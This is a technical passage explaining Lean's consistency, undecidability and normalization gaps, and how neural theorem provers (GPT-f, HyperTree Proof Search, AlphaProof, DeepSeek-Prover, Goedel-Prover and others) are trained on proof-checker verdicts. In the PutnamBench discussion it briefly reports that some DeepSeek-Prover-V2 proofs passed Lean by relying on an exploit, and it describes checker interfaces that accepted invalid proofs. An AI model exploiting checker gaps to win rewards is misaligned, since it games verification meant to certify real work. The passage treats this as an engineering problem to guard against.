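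Lean marks these proofs with axioms, too. Until early 2026, `#print axioms` reported a general one called `Lean.trustCompiler`, and the kernel itself called the compiled code. In February, Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that the tactic now runs the calculation and records its result as a new axiom, such as the claim that this sum equals 500,500. The list of axioms therefore shows each result that depends on the compiler, under a name that contains `_native`. The contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, don't allow `native_decide` at all.

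### Why Lean is consistent

Howard's argument for consistency used the facts that simplifying a term never changes its type and that simplification always ends. Lean lacks the first property, according to its own manual, and it also lacks the second. Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, instead argues for consistency by translating Lean into set theory.

In this translation, as Carneiro explains it, each type becomes a set and each term becomes an element of the set for its type. Since all proofs of a proposition are equal, a true proposition becomes a set with exactly one element, and a false one becomes the empty set. Carneiro proves that every rule of Lean, including the three axioms, respects the translation. A closed proof of falsity would have to be an element of the empty set, so there is none. The argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can simplify the proofs.

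Lean's consistency depends on an assumption beyond ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean's universes correspond to sets so large that ZFC doesn't prove they exist. Each further universe needs another "inaccessible cardinal", a size that the usual constructions can't reach from smaller sets. Any single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals. Conversely, Lean can construct a model of ZFC with any finite number of them. Lean is therefore consistent exactly if, for every n, ZFC remains consistent with the assumption that there are n inaccessible cardinals. Most mathematicians who accept ZFC would probably not worry about this added assumption, but by Gödel's theorem neither Lean nor the extended ZFC can prove its own consistency.

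The thesis is about Lean 3, and Carneiro acknowledges that it doesn't cover everything in Lean 4, which has more general inductive types and an extra rule for equality between structures. When he tried to check the thesis's proofs in Lean, he found a mistake that affects the theorem that any two types of the same term are definitionally equal. He now calls this theorem a conjecture. The consistency proof doesn't need it, but a proof that the kernel's program is correct would need some form of it.

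### Equalities that no program can decide

The thesis also showed that no program can correctly decide every case of definitional equality in Lean's theory. This undecidability comes from recursion. `Nat.rec` covers functions that count down one step at a time. For other recursive functions, Lean uses accessibility. A value is accessible if every chain of recursive calls starting from it ends.

Suppose the recursion counts upwards, from 0 to 1 to 2 and so on. This never ends, so 0 isn't accessible. But an author can still assume, inside a proof, that `h` is a proof that it is. People make false assumptions all the time in proofs by contradiction, and the checker has to process the terms that depend on them. Given `h`, the author can pick any computer program and define:

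```
f n  =  f (n + 1)   if the program is still running after n steps
        0           otherwise
```

`f 0` simplifies to 0 if the program eventually stops, and the simplification continues forever if it doesn't. An algorithm that could always decide whether `f 0` is definitionally equal to 0 could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

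`f 0` can keep reducing even though `h` is a variable, like n in 0 + n. Accessibility is a proposition, so all its proofs are equal, and the theory allows replacing `h` with a proof in the form that the next step needs. The exception that lets programs use certain proofs then allows the recursion to continue.

Lean's kernel avoids the problem by not looking for such replacements. It accepts two expressions as equal only if they are equal in the theory, but it misses some of the theory's equalities. In Lean's test *corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc*, the kernel accepts that a first expression equals a second and that the second equals a third, but rejects the proof when it has to compare the first and third directly. The second expression contains the replacement proof, which the kernel would otherwise have to construct itself.

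Lean rejects some valid proofs. Kupiainen asked about this on the user forum and reported the replies in *The axiomatic details of Lean* (2019). Floris van Doorn said that an author can always get the proof accepted by supplying more information, and that he had never needed to. Chris Hughes thought the problem came up quite often with recursion on accessibility, but hardly anywhere else.

### A proof that simplifies forever

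Carneiro had hoped to prove that simplification in Lean always ends, but *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) showed that it doesn't. The paper's example uses a function, `cast`, that converts a proof of A into a proof of B if A = B. Simplification removes `cast` when A and B are definitionally equal, regardless of how A = B was proved.

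Let T be the true proposition "for all propositions p, p implies p". Their terms, adapted to the notation used here, are:

```
delta : T → T   :=  fun z => z (T → T) id z
omega : T       :=  fun A a => cast (…) delta
```

Here `id` is the function that returns its argument, and the dots stand for a proof that T → T equals A. As a proof of T, `omega` takes any proposition A with a proof `a` and has to return a proof of A. It could simply return `a`. Instead it takes `delta`, which proves T → T, and casts it to a proof of A. This is legitimate because T → T and A are both true, so each implies the other, and `propext` makes them equal. Now apply `delta` to `omega`:

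```
delta omega  →  omega (T → T) id omega  →  cast (…) delta omega  →  delta omega
```

Partway through the reduction, A is T → T, so `cast` converts T → T to itself and disappears. This returns the original term, much like Curry's `(fun x => x x) (fun x => x x)`. But `delta omega` proves only T, which also has an ordinary proof, so unlike Curry's program it doesn't make the logic inconsistent.

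The kernel rarely simplifies proofs, because it treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. But it may have to when data depend on a proof. Carneiro gives an example in which checking that an expression equals 1 sends Lean into this loop. In practice, a time or depth limit stops it. Carneiro's own checker stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib. As far as Lean's developers know, such a loop has occurred only in code written to cause one.

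None of this threatens soundness, which concerns only the proofs that the kernel accepts. A correctly programmed kernel accepts only proofs that follow the rules of the theory, and the translation into sets shows that those rules never lead to a contradiction. Even a kernel that rejected every proof would be sound. In a training reward, a score of 0 is therefore weaker evidence than a score of 1, because a model may receive a 0 for a correct proof that takes too long to check. Lean 4's kernel has also had programming errors that did affect soundness, but those are separate from the gaps in the theory.

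### What Lean runs after the check

Much of Howard's table still applies to Lean. A proof is a typed term, a proof of "A implies B" is a function, and induction is recursion. Proofs of "or" and "there exists" still contain a label or a value, but programs that compute data can't use that information. Simplification is no longer guaranteed to end, but the consistency argument doesn't require it to.

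Lean's compiler erases the proofs in the definitions it compiles. For example, Lean's manual defines a function `nextOdd` that finds the first odd number at or above k. Its type requires a number paired with a proof that the number is odd and equal to k or k + 1. The definition calculates the number, which is k if k is odd and k + 1 otherwise, and uses tactics to build the proof.

The proof depends on all three standard axioms, including choice. The function still runs because the compiler translates only the part that calculates the number. It returns 5 when given either 4 or 5. If that part used choice, the author would have to mark the function as `noncomputable`, and Lean would generate no code for it.

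This resembles extraction in Coq, but Lean does it whenever somebody compiles a program. The theorem `zero_plus` leaves nothing to compile because the whole term is a proof. Most mathematics formalized in Lean consists of theorems like this, and their proofs usually rely on classical reasoning at some point. Lean checks the proof terms but never executes them as programs.

Separating checking from execution also gives programmers more freedom. A function marked `partial` may run forever. The compiler translates it as written, but the kernel treats it as an opaque constant, so no proof can use how it computes. For ordinary recursive functions, the elaborator sends the compiler the original definition and the kernel a version built from terms like `Nat.rec`, which guarantees that the function halts.

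### Mathlib

Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. By October 2026 it had nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines from over 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. AI systems can now produce Lean code much faster than Mathlib's contributors have. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines and took 11 days to generate.

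A shared library helps because training requires problems, and most problems can't be stated without definitions. Developers who want a model to prove something about continuous functions or prime ideals can use Mathlib's definitions instead of writing new ones, which might contain mistakes. They can also train the model on the library's theorems, along with proofs that Lean has accepted, before it attempts any proofs itself.

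The library also shortens the proofs that a model has to find. A proof can cite the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about vectors, in one line. Shorter proofs matter when the reward is 1 or 0, because a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Practically every attempt at an exercise about complex numbers would score 0 if the model first had to build up the number systems from scratch, as van Benthem Jutting did in Automath.

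## The proof checker becomes a source of reward, 2019 to 2025

In the proof that 0 + n = n, the `induction` tactic replaces one goal with two, and the next two tactics close one each. A training program can treat this process as a one-player game. The state is the set of remaining goals, an action is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain and the checker accepts the proof. From 2019 on, researchers at Google, OpenAI and Meta trained neural networks to play this game in proof assistants with very different designs.

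### HOL Light and Metamath

*HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) used HOL Light, a descendant of LCF. Its network read a goal as text and chose one of 41 tactics and a list of earlier theorems for the tactic to use. In each round of training, the system attempted 2,000 randomly chosen theorems for up to 300 seconds each. It added the steps of every successful proof to the training data and used the latest version of the network in the next round.

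The best version proved 38.9% of 3,225 theorems held back from training. Similar networks that only imitated human proofs proved about 32%, so the checker's verdicts helped, but imitation accounted for most of the result. The system could also learn without human proofs, though it did worse in preliminary experiments.

In HOL Light, as in any LCF system, only a trusted core can create a theorem, and that core has about 400 lines of OCaml. But the search program ran outside OCaml, so a mistake in it could have made a failed proof look successful. Bansal and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that converts a finished proof into OCaml code, which the core then checks.

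OpenAI's first prover, GPT-f, used an even simpler checker. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, chose Metamath, whose only rule is to substitute expressions for the variables in a theorem. A program of a few hundred lines can check its proofs. The state is again a goal, and an action names an earlier theorem and the substitutions to make in it:

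```
goal:         (3 + 2) = 5
theorem:      from A = B and B = C, conclude A = C
substitute:   A is (3 + 2),  B is (4 + 1),  C is 5
new goals:    (3 + 2) = (4 + 1)   and   (4 + 1) = 5
```

The goal determines A and C, but B could be any expression. Here 4 + 1 works well for B, because the second new goal is then the definition of 5. Older theorem provers were weak at inventing such expressions, and Polu and Sutskever thought a language model might be better at it.

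GPT-f learned from the checker in two ways. It trained on the steps of its own successful proofs and learned to predict whether a search would prove a given goal. Later searches used these predictions to decide which goal to work on next. Two rounds of this training raised the share of validation theorems it proved from 42.6% to 47.2%. With longer searches and 32 attempts per theorem, it proved 56.22% of about 1,000 test theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of its proofs into their library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

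### Expert iteration in Lean

Polu and Sutskever compared proving theorems to playing Go, since a program can determine success automatically in both. But a Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins some games at every stage of training, while a theorem's difficulty does not adjust to the prover. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues tried to make up for the missing opponent with a large supply of statements of varying difficulty.

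They used Lean, where the state is the list of open goals and an action is a tactic written out as text. Their training method was expert iteration, which samples attempts at each theorem, keeps those that Lean accepts, trains the model on them and repeats. Here is an invented example with four theorems and eight attempts at each per round. The table shows how many attempts Lean accepts:

| Theorem | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
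|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, Lean accepts 5 of the 32 attempts. The program adds those five proofs to the training data and discards the other 27 attempts. Suppose B and C depend on the same unusual step. Before training, each attempt at C has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. Training on the proof of B makes the model more likely to produce that step. If each attempt at C now has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance for eight attempts is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Without retraining, the model would need about 410 attempts for the same chance.

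The proof of D needs an idea that none of the other proofs use. Every attempt fails, so D adds nothing to the training data, no matter how many rounds are run. The model can make progress on D only by learning the idea elsewhere, for instance from an easier theorem that also needs it.

To test this, Polu and colleagues wrote a program that generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, with 800 at each of seven levels of difficulty. Without retraining, the model never proved any inequality at the hardest level, even as they sampled more attempts. With expert iteration, it proved only six of the 800, but nobody had given it a proof of any inequality that hard.

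The method also helped with ordinary mathematics. Over nine iterations, the share of Mathlib training theorems that the model could prove rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. By the end, over 90% of its training data came from its own searches.

The main test was miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, with half reserved for final testing. To prepare the model, the researchers translated the statements of 327 exercises into Lean, mostly from competition textbooks. This takes much less work than writing formal proofs, and the model found proofs for 100 of them. It then solved 36.6% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each. The researchers reported that it could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that a later system, Seed-Prover, solves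 99.6%.

### Searching through many goals at once

When a tactic splits a goal into three, a prover has to prove all three, whereas a chess program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, designed a search for this situation. Their model has a policy, which proposes tactics for a goal, and a critic, which estimates the probability that the search can prove the goal. A proved goal has the value 1, and a goal for which the checker has rejected every proposed tactic has the value 0.

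The value of a tactic is the product of the values of the goals it leaves. If one tactic leaves two goals with estimated values of 0.9 and 0.5, its value is 0.45, so a tactic that leaves a single goal with an estimated value of 0.6 looks better. Multiplying assumes that the goals are independent, an assumption Lample and colleagues made for simplicity. The search also takes into account the policy's probability for each tactic and how often that tactic has already been tried.

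In this design, the policy trains only on successful proofs, while the critic also learns from goals in searches that ran out of time. Training runs continuously, and the programs that search for proofs regularly fetch the newest model instead of waiting for a round to finish.

The researchers tested the method in Metamath, in Lean and in Equations, a small system of their own for proving identities such as trigonometric ones. In Metamath, the model eventually proved 82.6% of the validation theorems, after training on their statements but not their human proofs. On test theorems outside its training, it reached 72.4%, up from 61.2% before this training. In Lean, it solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems. The biggest gain came in Equations, which had no human proofs to train on. A model trained only on randomly generated theorems proved at most 36% of the 160 identities, but continuous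 training raised this to 91.3%.

The model's performance also depended on which successful proofs it learned from. In a smaller experiment with Equations, it solved 40.6% of the identities when it trained on every proof it had found, and 78.1% when it trained only on the shortest proof of each goal. A plain reward of 1 or 0 is the same for short and long proofs, so the developers had to add a preference for short proofs themselves.

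### What the reward needs from the checker

Neither HOL Light nor Metamath treats propositions as types, yet both gave usable training signals before expert iteration came to Lean. A reward therefore requires a mechanical checker that is fast enough to run many thousands of times and reliable enough to trust, but the checker doesn't have to be based on the Curry-Howard correspondence. Lample and colleagues provided especially good evidence for this when they used essentially the same method with three checkers and it worked with all of them.

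Lean proofs are typically ten times shorter than Metamath proofs, according to Polu and colleagues. This practical advantage comes from tactics, which do many small steps at once, and HOL Light has it too without using the Curry-Howard correspondence. Polu and Sutskever estimate that formal mathematics is 10 to 20 times as long as the informal original in Metamath, but only one to three times as long in HOL Light, Coq and Lean.

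Types also rule out expressions such as `Nat.succ "two"`, even in statements that an AI system has translated. For Metamath, Polu and Sutskever had to include a parser to check that the model's expressions were grammatical. HOL Light has types for numbers and functions too, so this benefit doesn't depend on treating propositions as types either.

Proof terms do add something of their own. Lean's tactics sometimes build incorrect terms, so Lample and colleagues had the kernel check the term after every tactic. The kernel can't process the gaps in an unfinished term, so the researchers replaced each gap with a variable and put a `fun` in front. For example, after a tactic has split the goal "B and A" into the goals B and A, the unfinished proof becomes:

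```
fun b a => (b, a)   :   B → A → B × A
```

The kernel can check this function before anyone has proved A or B. Under the correspondence, an unfinished proof is a function from the missing proofs to the finished one. Checking that function early lets the search discard a faulty tactic before spending computing time on the goals that tactic leaves. An LCF-style tactic also returns a function that builds the final theorem, and the final verdict would be the same, but the system normally runs that function only after the smaller goals have been proved.

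### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. Kripner and Straka explain the method and follow it closely in their own prover.

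The environment is Lean, the states are again goals, and the actions are tactics. Lean responds to each tactic with an error or with the remaining goals, which the search can work on separately. As in HyperTree Proof Search, the network both proposes tactics and estimates how much further each branch of the proof has to go.

The search repeatedly follows the most promising branches to an unexplored goal, tries new tactics there, and updates its estimates along the way back. AlphaProof runs a single search for each theorem, whereas a chess program starts a new search after each move. It could get stuck if the first tactics it tried on a goal were all poor choices, so it keeps sampling new tactics for goals it has already visited.

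The reward for a proof is −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, meaning the number of tactics on its longest branch. The earlier proof of 0 + n = n contains three tactics, but its longest branch has two, so it earns −2. A one-tactic proof would earn −1. The system therefore learns to prefer short proofs and to split a goal into parts that it can prove on separate branches.

Training at this scale requires far more problems than people have written in Lean. DeepMind fine-tuned its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to Nature Asia, this produced 80 million formal statements, about 80 for each original problem. AlphaProof had to find the formal proofs itself.

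Many of the translations were presumably wrong. Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind’s latest*, reports the view of Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's lead developers, that approximate translations can be useful too. The reason is that Lean's verdict concerns the formal statement, whatever the original problem was. Take the exercise of proving n < n² for every natural number n ≥ 2, and three ways to mistranslate it:

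- If the translation has n ≥ 3, the statement is still true, and its proof is good practice for the original.
- If the translation leaves out the condition on n, the statement is false, because 0 < 0² fails.
- If the translation requires both n < 2 and n > 2, no number qualifies, so the statement is true for a trivial reason.

A system that could only prove statements would waste every attempt on the false one, as with theorem D. AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement by proving its negation. It could disprove this one with n = 0, and that proof would also be training data. The system learns very little from the trivial statement, but it soon stops spending much time on it. A program that Kripner and Straka call the matchmaker chooses the problems, and it picks a theorem less often if the prover has succeeded several times in a row or has never succeeded after a number of attempts.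 The prover then spends most of its time on problems it can solve only some of the time.

Translation errors of this kind mostly waste computing time. They would matter far more in an exam, where a proof of the wrong statement earns no credit.

### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, and the formal statement has to include that answer before anyone can prove it. DeepMind's team had also developed systems that worked in ordinary language to find such answers.

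For the hardest problems, training continued during the contest. AlphaProof generated variations of a contest problem, tried to prove or disprove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. If a problem concerns all whole numbers, for instance, a variation might concern only the even ones. This is the same remedy as for theorem D, except that the system writes the easier theorems itself, for one particular problem. Training on the variations makes the right steps more likely, and none of the variations has to appear in the final proof.

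AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42 points. That was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

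The students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. The AI systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others, so the comparison with a silver medalist applies to the score, not the time. The comparison also leaves out the translation, which the students didn't need.

### Rebuilding the method in the open

Neither DeepMind nor Meta released the code or training data for their provers, AlphaProof and HyperTree Proof Search, so few researchers outside these companies could study provers of this kind. In October 2026, Kripner and Straka, at Charles University in Prague, published NanoProof with all of its code, data and weights. They trained a network from scratch on general mathematical text and then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They then trained it for 45 hours by having it attempt proofs of 96,967 machine-translated statements, using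 one computer with eight graphics processors and two other computers to run Lean.

NanoProof solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. HyperTree Proof Search solved 41.0% with roughly 90 times as much computing power as NanoProof, and AlphaProof used more than 10,000 times as much. These ratios are rough because Kripner and Straka had to estimate some of the figures and the systems used different versions of Lean.

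They spent much of their engineering effort cleaning up what the search produced. In one run, the program could remove unnecessary tactics from 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. It also rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to an earlier goal in the same branch. The software that connected the prover to Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, so they rechecked every proof as a separate Lean file, much as Bansal and colleagues had rechecked theirs with HOL Light's core.

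NanoProof isn't strong enough for olympiad problems, and the best provers now start from large language models pretrained on enormous amounts of text. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes how some of these systems replace explicit search with reasoning inside the model. Nobody knows yet whether a small network with good search could match them with the same computing power.

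## Training language models on Lean's verdicts, 2024 to 2026

AlphaProof and NanoProof choose one tactic at a time and check each one in Lean. A language model can instead write a whole proof, often after long reasoning in ordinary language, and submit it to Lean once. Training then requires only Lean's verdict, which serves as a verifiable reward.

### Comparing attempts at the same theorem

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each theorem, the model writes a group of proofs, and the training program gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. It then converts the rewards into advantages, as Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, set out:

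```
A  =  (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)
```

This is the calculation from the earlier example, in which one of four attempts succeeded. If Lean accepts two proofs out of eight, the advantages are the same, because the share of successes is the same. They change with the number of accepted proofs:

| Accepted, out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
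|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for more than a common one. The model learns nothing from the groups in the first and last rows.

The training step then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over all the tokens (the short pieces of text that the model writes one after another):

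```
min( ρ · A,  clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )
```

Here ρ is the token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and every token in a proof has the same A. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making an accepted proof's tokens more probable stops improving the objective once they are 1.2 times as probable as before, and making a rejected proof's tokens less probable stops improving it once they are 0.8 times as probable. This limits how much a single lucky proof can change the model. GRPO normally also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

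HyperTree Proof Search required training a critic to estimate how promising a goal was. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that GRPO needs no critic, because it compares each proof with the other attempts at the same theorem. Larger groups of attempts are less likely to fail completely. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, every attempt fails 92% of the time in a group of eight and 72% of the time in a group of 32. Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, so they had 8,192 proofs to check in each round.

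Developers also select theorems of suitable difficulty. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) used only those that the model proved at least once but in no more than three quarters of its attempts. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) required between one and four successes in eight attempts, which left 3,800 statements for one of their starting models and 1,700 for a stronger one. As a prover improves, it therefore needs harder problems, and Ji and colleagues suspect that a shortage of them is one reason their stronger model improved so little.

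### Four provers from 2025

The first results were modest. In 2024, reinforcement learning raised the share of miniF2F test problems that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could prove within 32 attempts from 48.2% to 50.0%. Four systems released in 2025 did much better, mainly because their developers changed what the models learned before and during reinforcement learning.

Ren and colleagues began with theorems that a small prover, with 7 billion parameters, could not prove in one piece. They had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model, write a sketch of each proof in Lean with `sorry` in place of the details. An invented example shows the idea:

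```
theorem T (x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (x - y) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (x - y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 - 2 * x * y + y ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

The small prover then tries to prove `h1` and `h2` as separate theorems. If it proves both, a program replaces the `sorry`s with the two proofs to complete the proof of T. The sketch acts as a function from proofs of `h1` and `h2` to a proof of T, like the unfinished proofs in HyperTree Proof Search.

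This produced hundreds of proofs, which the researchers combined with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and used to prepare a 671-billion-parameter model for GRPO. During GRPO, the model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure. Lean's verdict does not depend on whether a proof follows its plan, so early in training the researchers added a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas. They report that the penalty improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

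The Numina group and the company Moonshot AI developed Kimina-Prover, which alternates between informal reasoning and fragments of Lean code before it writes the final proof. The model uses no tree search and no critic, according to *Kimina-Prover*, the abstract of a talk at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. According to slides from ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, the model first learned this pattern of alternation from about 20,000 examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To keep the model from abandoning the pattern during reinforcement learning, the developers filtered out attempts that didn't follow it. They also discarded some failed attempts at random.

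Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 to correct its own mistakes. In half of its reinforcement learning tasks, the model had to write a new proof, and in the other half it had to repair a failed proof using Lean's error messages. When the model couldn't prove a theorem, the researchers extracted the goals its attempts had left open and used them and their negations as new, often easier problems.

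Late in training, the model did better with one attempt per problem but worse with 32, because its attempts had become too similar. Averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the starting model restored some of the variety.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model that can make up to 28 tool calls during each attempt at a proof. With each call, it can submit a single lemma to Lean, search Mathlib or run a Python program. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, the model can use it without writing it out again. A finished proof receives a reward of +1 and a failure −1. In GRPO, these rewards would give the same advantages as 1 and 0, but ByteDance used a different algorithm. Over about 1,000 training steps, the model's success rate on its training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from 15 to 10.

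The table gives the four systems' scores on miniF2F and on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for university students. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one attempt. The size of PutnamBench varies between versions.

| Prover | Date | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 8,192 attempts | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview (72 billion parameters) | April 2025 | 68.9% | 80.7% | 10 of 644 (7-billion version, 192 attempts) |
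| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion) | April 2025 | 82.4% | 88.9% | 49 of 658 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | August 2025 | 88.1% | 92.2% | 86 of 644 (184 attempts, with self-correction) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | not reported | not reported | 580 of 660 (10 days on one H20 processor per problem) |

Lin and colleagues credit DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with solving 47 PutnamBench problems rather than 49. Some of the model's proofs that Lean accepted turned out to rely on an exploit. Goedel-Prover-V2 beat it with about a twentieth of the parameters, but the smaller model was trained partly on proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generated.

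Seed-Prover's large lead comes partly from the system around the model. On its own, the model solved 359 of the 660 problems. The rest of its solutions came from a workflow in which one model writes an informal proof, a second turns it into a Lean sketch, and the prover works on the lemmas in parallel.

These scores don't isolate the reward's contribution. Ji and colleagues measured it more directly by applying plain reinforcement learning to two finished 7-billion-parameter provers. With 32 attempts on miniF2F, the small version of Kimina-Prover rose from 63.1% to 65.5%, while the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 stayed at 75.6%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already been through reinforcement learning, so its result shows only that further reinforcement learning added little.

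### Finer rewards from Lean's feedback

Lean also reports where the errors in a rejected proof are, and Kim and Yun used this information to give each tactic its own reward:

```
accepted proof:   every tactic                     1
rejected proof:   tactics before the first error   −0.05
                  all tactics from there on        −0.1
```

Tactics after the first error count as failures even if Lean reports no errors in them, because the model wrote them to continue a broken proof. The researchers subtract the group's average verdict from each tactic's reward and add the result to the ordinary advantage only at the tactic's first token, which is usually part of its name, such as `apply`.

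In the group with two accepted proofs out of eight, a rejected proof might have five tactics, of which the third fails. The first two tactics get −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and the other three get −0.35. Adding the proof's ordinary advantage of −0.58 gives −0.88 and −0.93. So training still makes the two correct tactics less likely, though it penalizes them slightly less than the other three. In an accepted proof, the first token of each tactic gets 0.75 + 1.73 = +2.48.

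Kim and Yun's main starting model proved 56.7% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO added 1.2 percentage points and the tactic rewards added 2.5. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, the tactic rewards added 1.4 points with 32 attempts and nothing with 64.

The gain may not come from locating the error. When the researchers gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, the model did slightly better on miniF2F with 32 attempts and slightly worse with 64, but it lost about a point on ProofNet. Much of the gain may come from the extra weight on the tokens that choose a tactic.

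Ji and colleagues tried three other additions to the reward, all applied only to accepted proofs, and found little benefit. The first depends on the number of tactics, the second on how powerful each tactic is according to a fixed list, and the third on how much each tactic reduces the number of open goals. With plain success or failure as the main reward, their model proved 68.4% of the 244 miniF2F test problems. The additions changed this to 69.2%, 68.0% and 67.2% respectively. These are differences of two, one and three problems, too small to show convincingly whether any of the additions helps or hurts.

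The third addition can fail to reward a step that the proof needs. In the proof that 0 + n = n, the `induction` tactic turns one goal into two, so by this measure it makes no progress and receives no reward. The two tactics that then close those goals receive all the credit, though they could not have completed the proof without `induction`.

These results don't contradict Kim and Yun's, because the two groups rewarded different things. Kim and Yun based their reward on which tactics fail in Lean. The list of powerful tactics and the count of goals are based on people's guesses about what a good proof looks like, which Lean doesn't check.

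Models can also benefit from reading Lean's error messages. Ji and colleagues trained their model to submit a proof during its reasoning, read the result and try again. The small Kimina-Prover reached 68.4% with this training, compared with 65.5% with plain reinforcement learning. The researchers left Lean's messages out of the training target, so that the model learned to respond to errors instead of predicting them.

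One of their examples concerns the theorem that an irrational number x times a nonzero rational number y is irrational. The model cited a theorem from Mathlib and gave it two arguments, a proof that x is irrational and a proof that y ≠ 0:

```
needed:     a proof that y ≠ 0, with y as a rational number
supplied:   a proof that y ≠ 0, with y as a real number
```

Lean reported a type mismatch and printed both types. In its next attempt, the model supplied the original assumption about the rational number, and Lean accepted the proof. Under Curry-Howard, the faulty step gave a function an argument of the wrong type, but an LCF system's `mp` function could report much the same mismatch.

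A model can learn to read Lean's error messages without any reward. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,000 faulty proofs by altering correct ones, then trained models to recover a working proof from the faulty one and Lean's message. The training raised the share of test proofs that a 4-billion-parameter model repaired on the first try from 1.1% to 27.4%. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion parameters, repaired 26.8%, although its developers normally let it try several times.

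### Checking thousands of proofs in time

If each of the 8,192 proofs in one of DeepSeek's training rounds took 15 seconds to check, a single copy of Lean would need 34 hours, and 500 copies would need about four minutes. *Kimina Lean Server* describes a program that runs many Lean processes in parallel and keeps imported libraries in memory, so that Lean doesn't have to load Mathlib again for every proof. In its developers' tests, the program checked proofs 1.5 to 2 times faster than earlier tools.

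Training programs also need a time limit on checking each proof. Kim and Yun compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs exceeded it. The 15-second limit gave the best balance, and limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun attribute this to tighter limits pushing the model towards short, standard proofs, which also work better on new problems.

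A time limit on checking can cause GRPO to train a model away from valid proofs. Suppose three of the eight proofs in a group are valid, but one of those three times out. Lean accepts the other two, and the valid proof that timed out gets an advantage of −0.58, so training makes it less likely. This particularly affects proofs by computation, which are short to write but can be slow to check.

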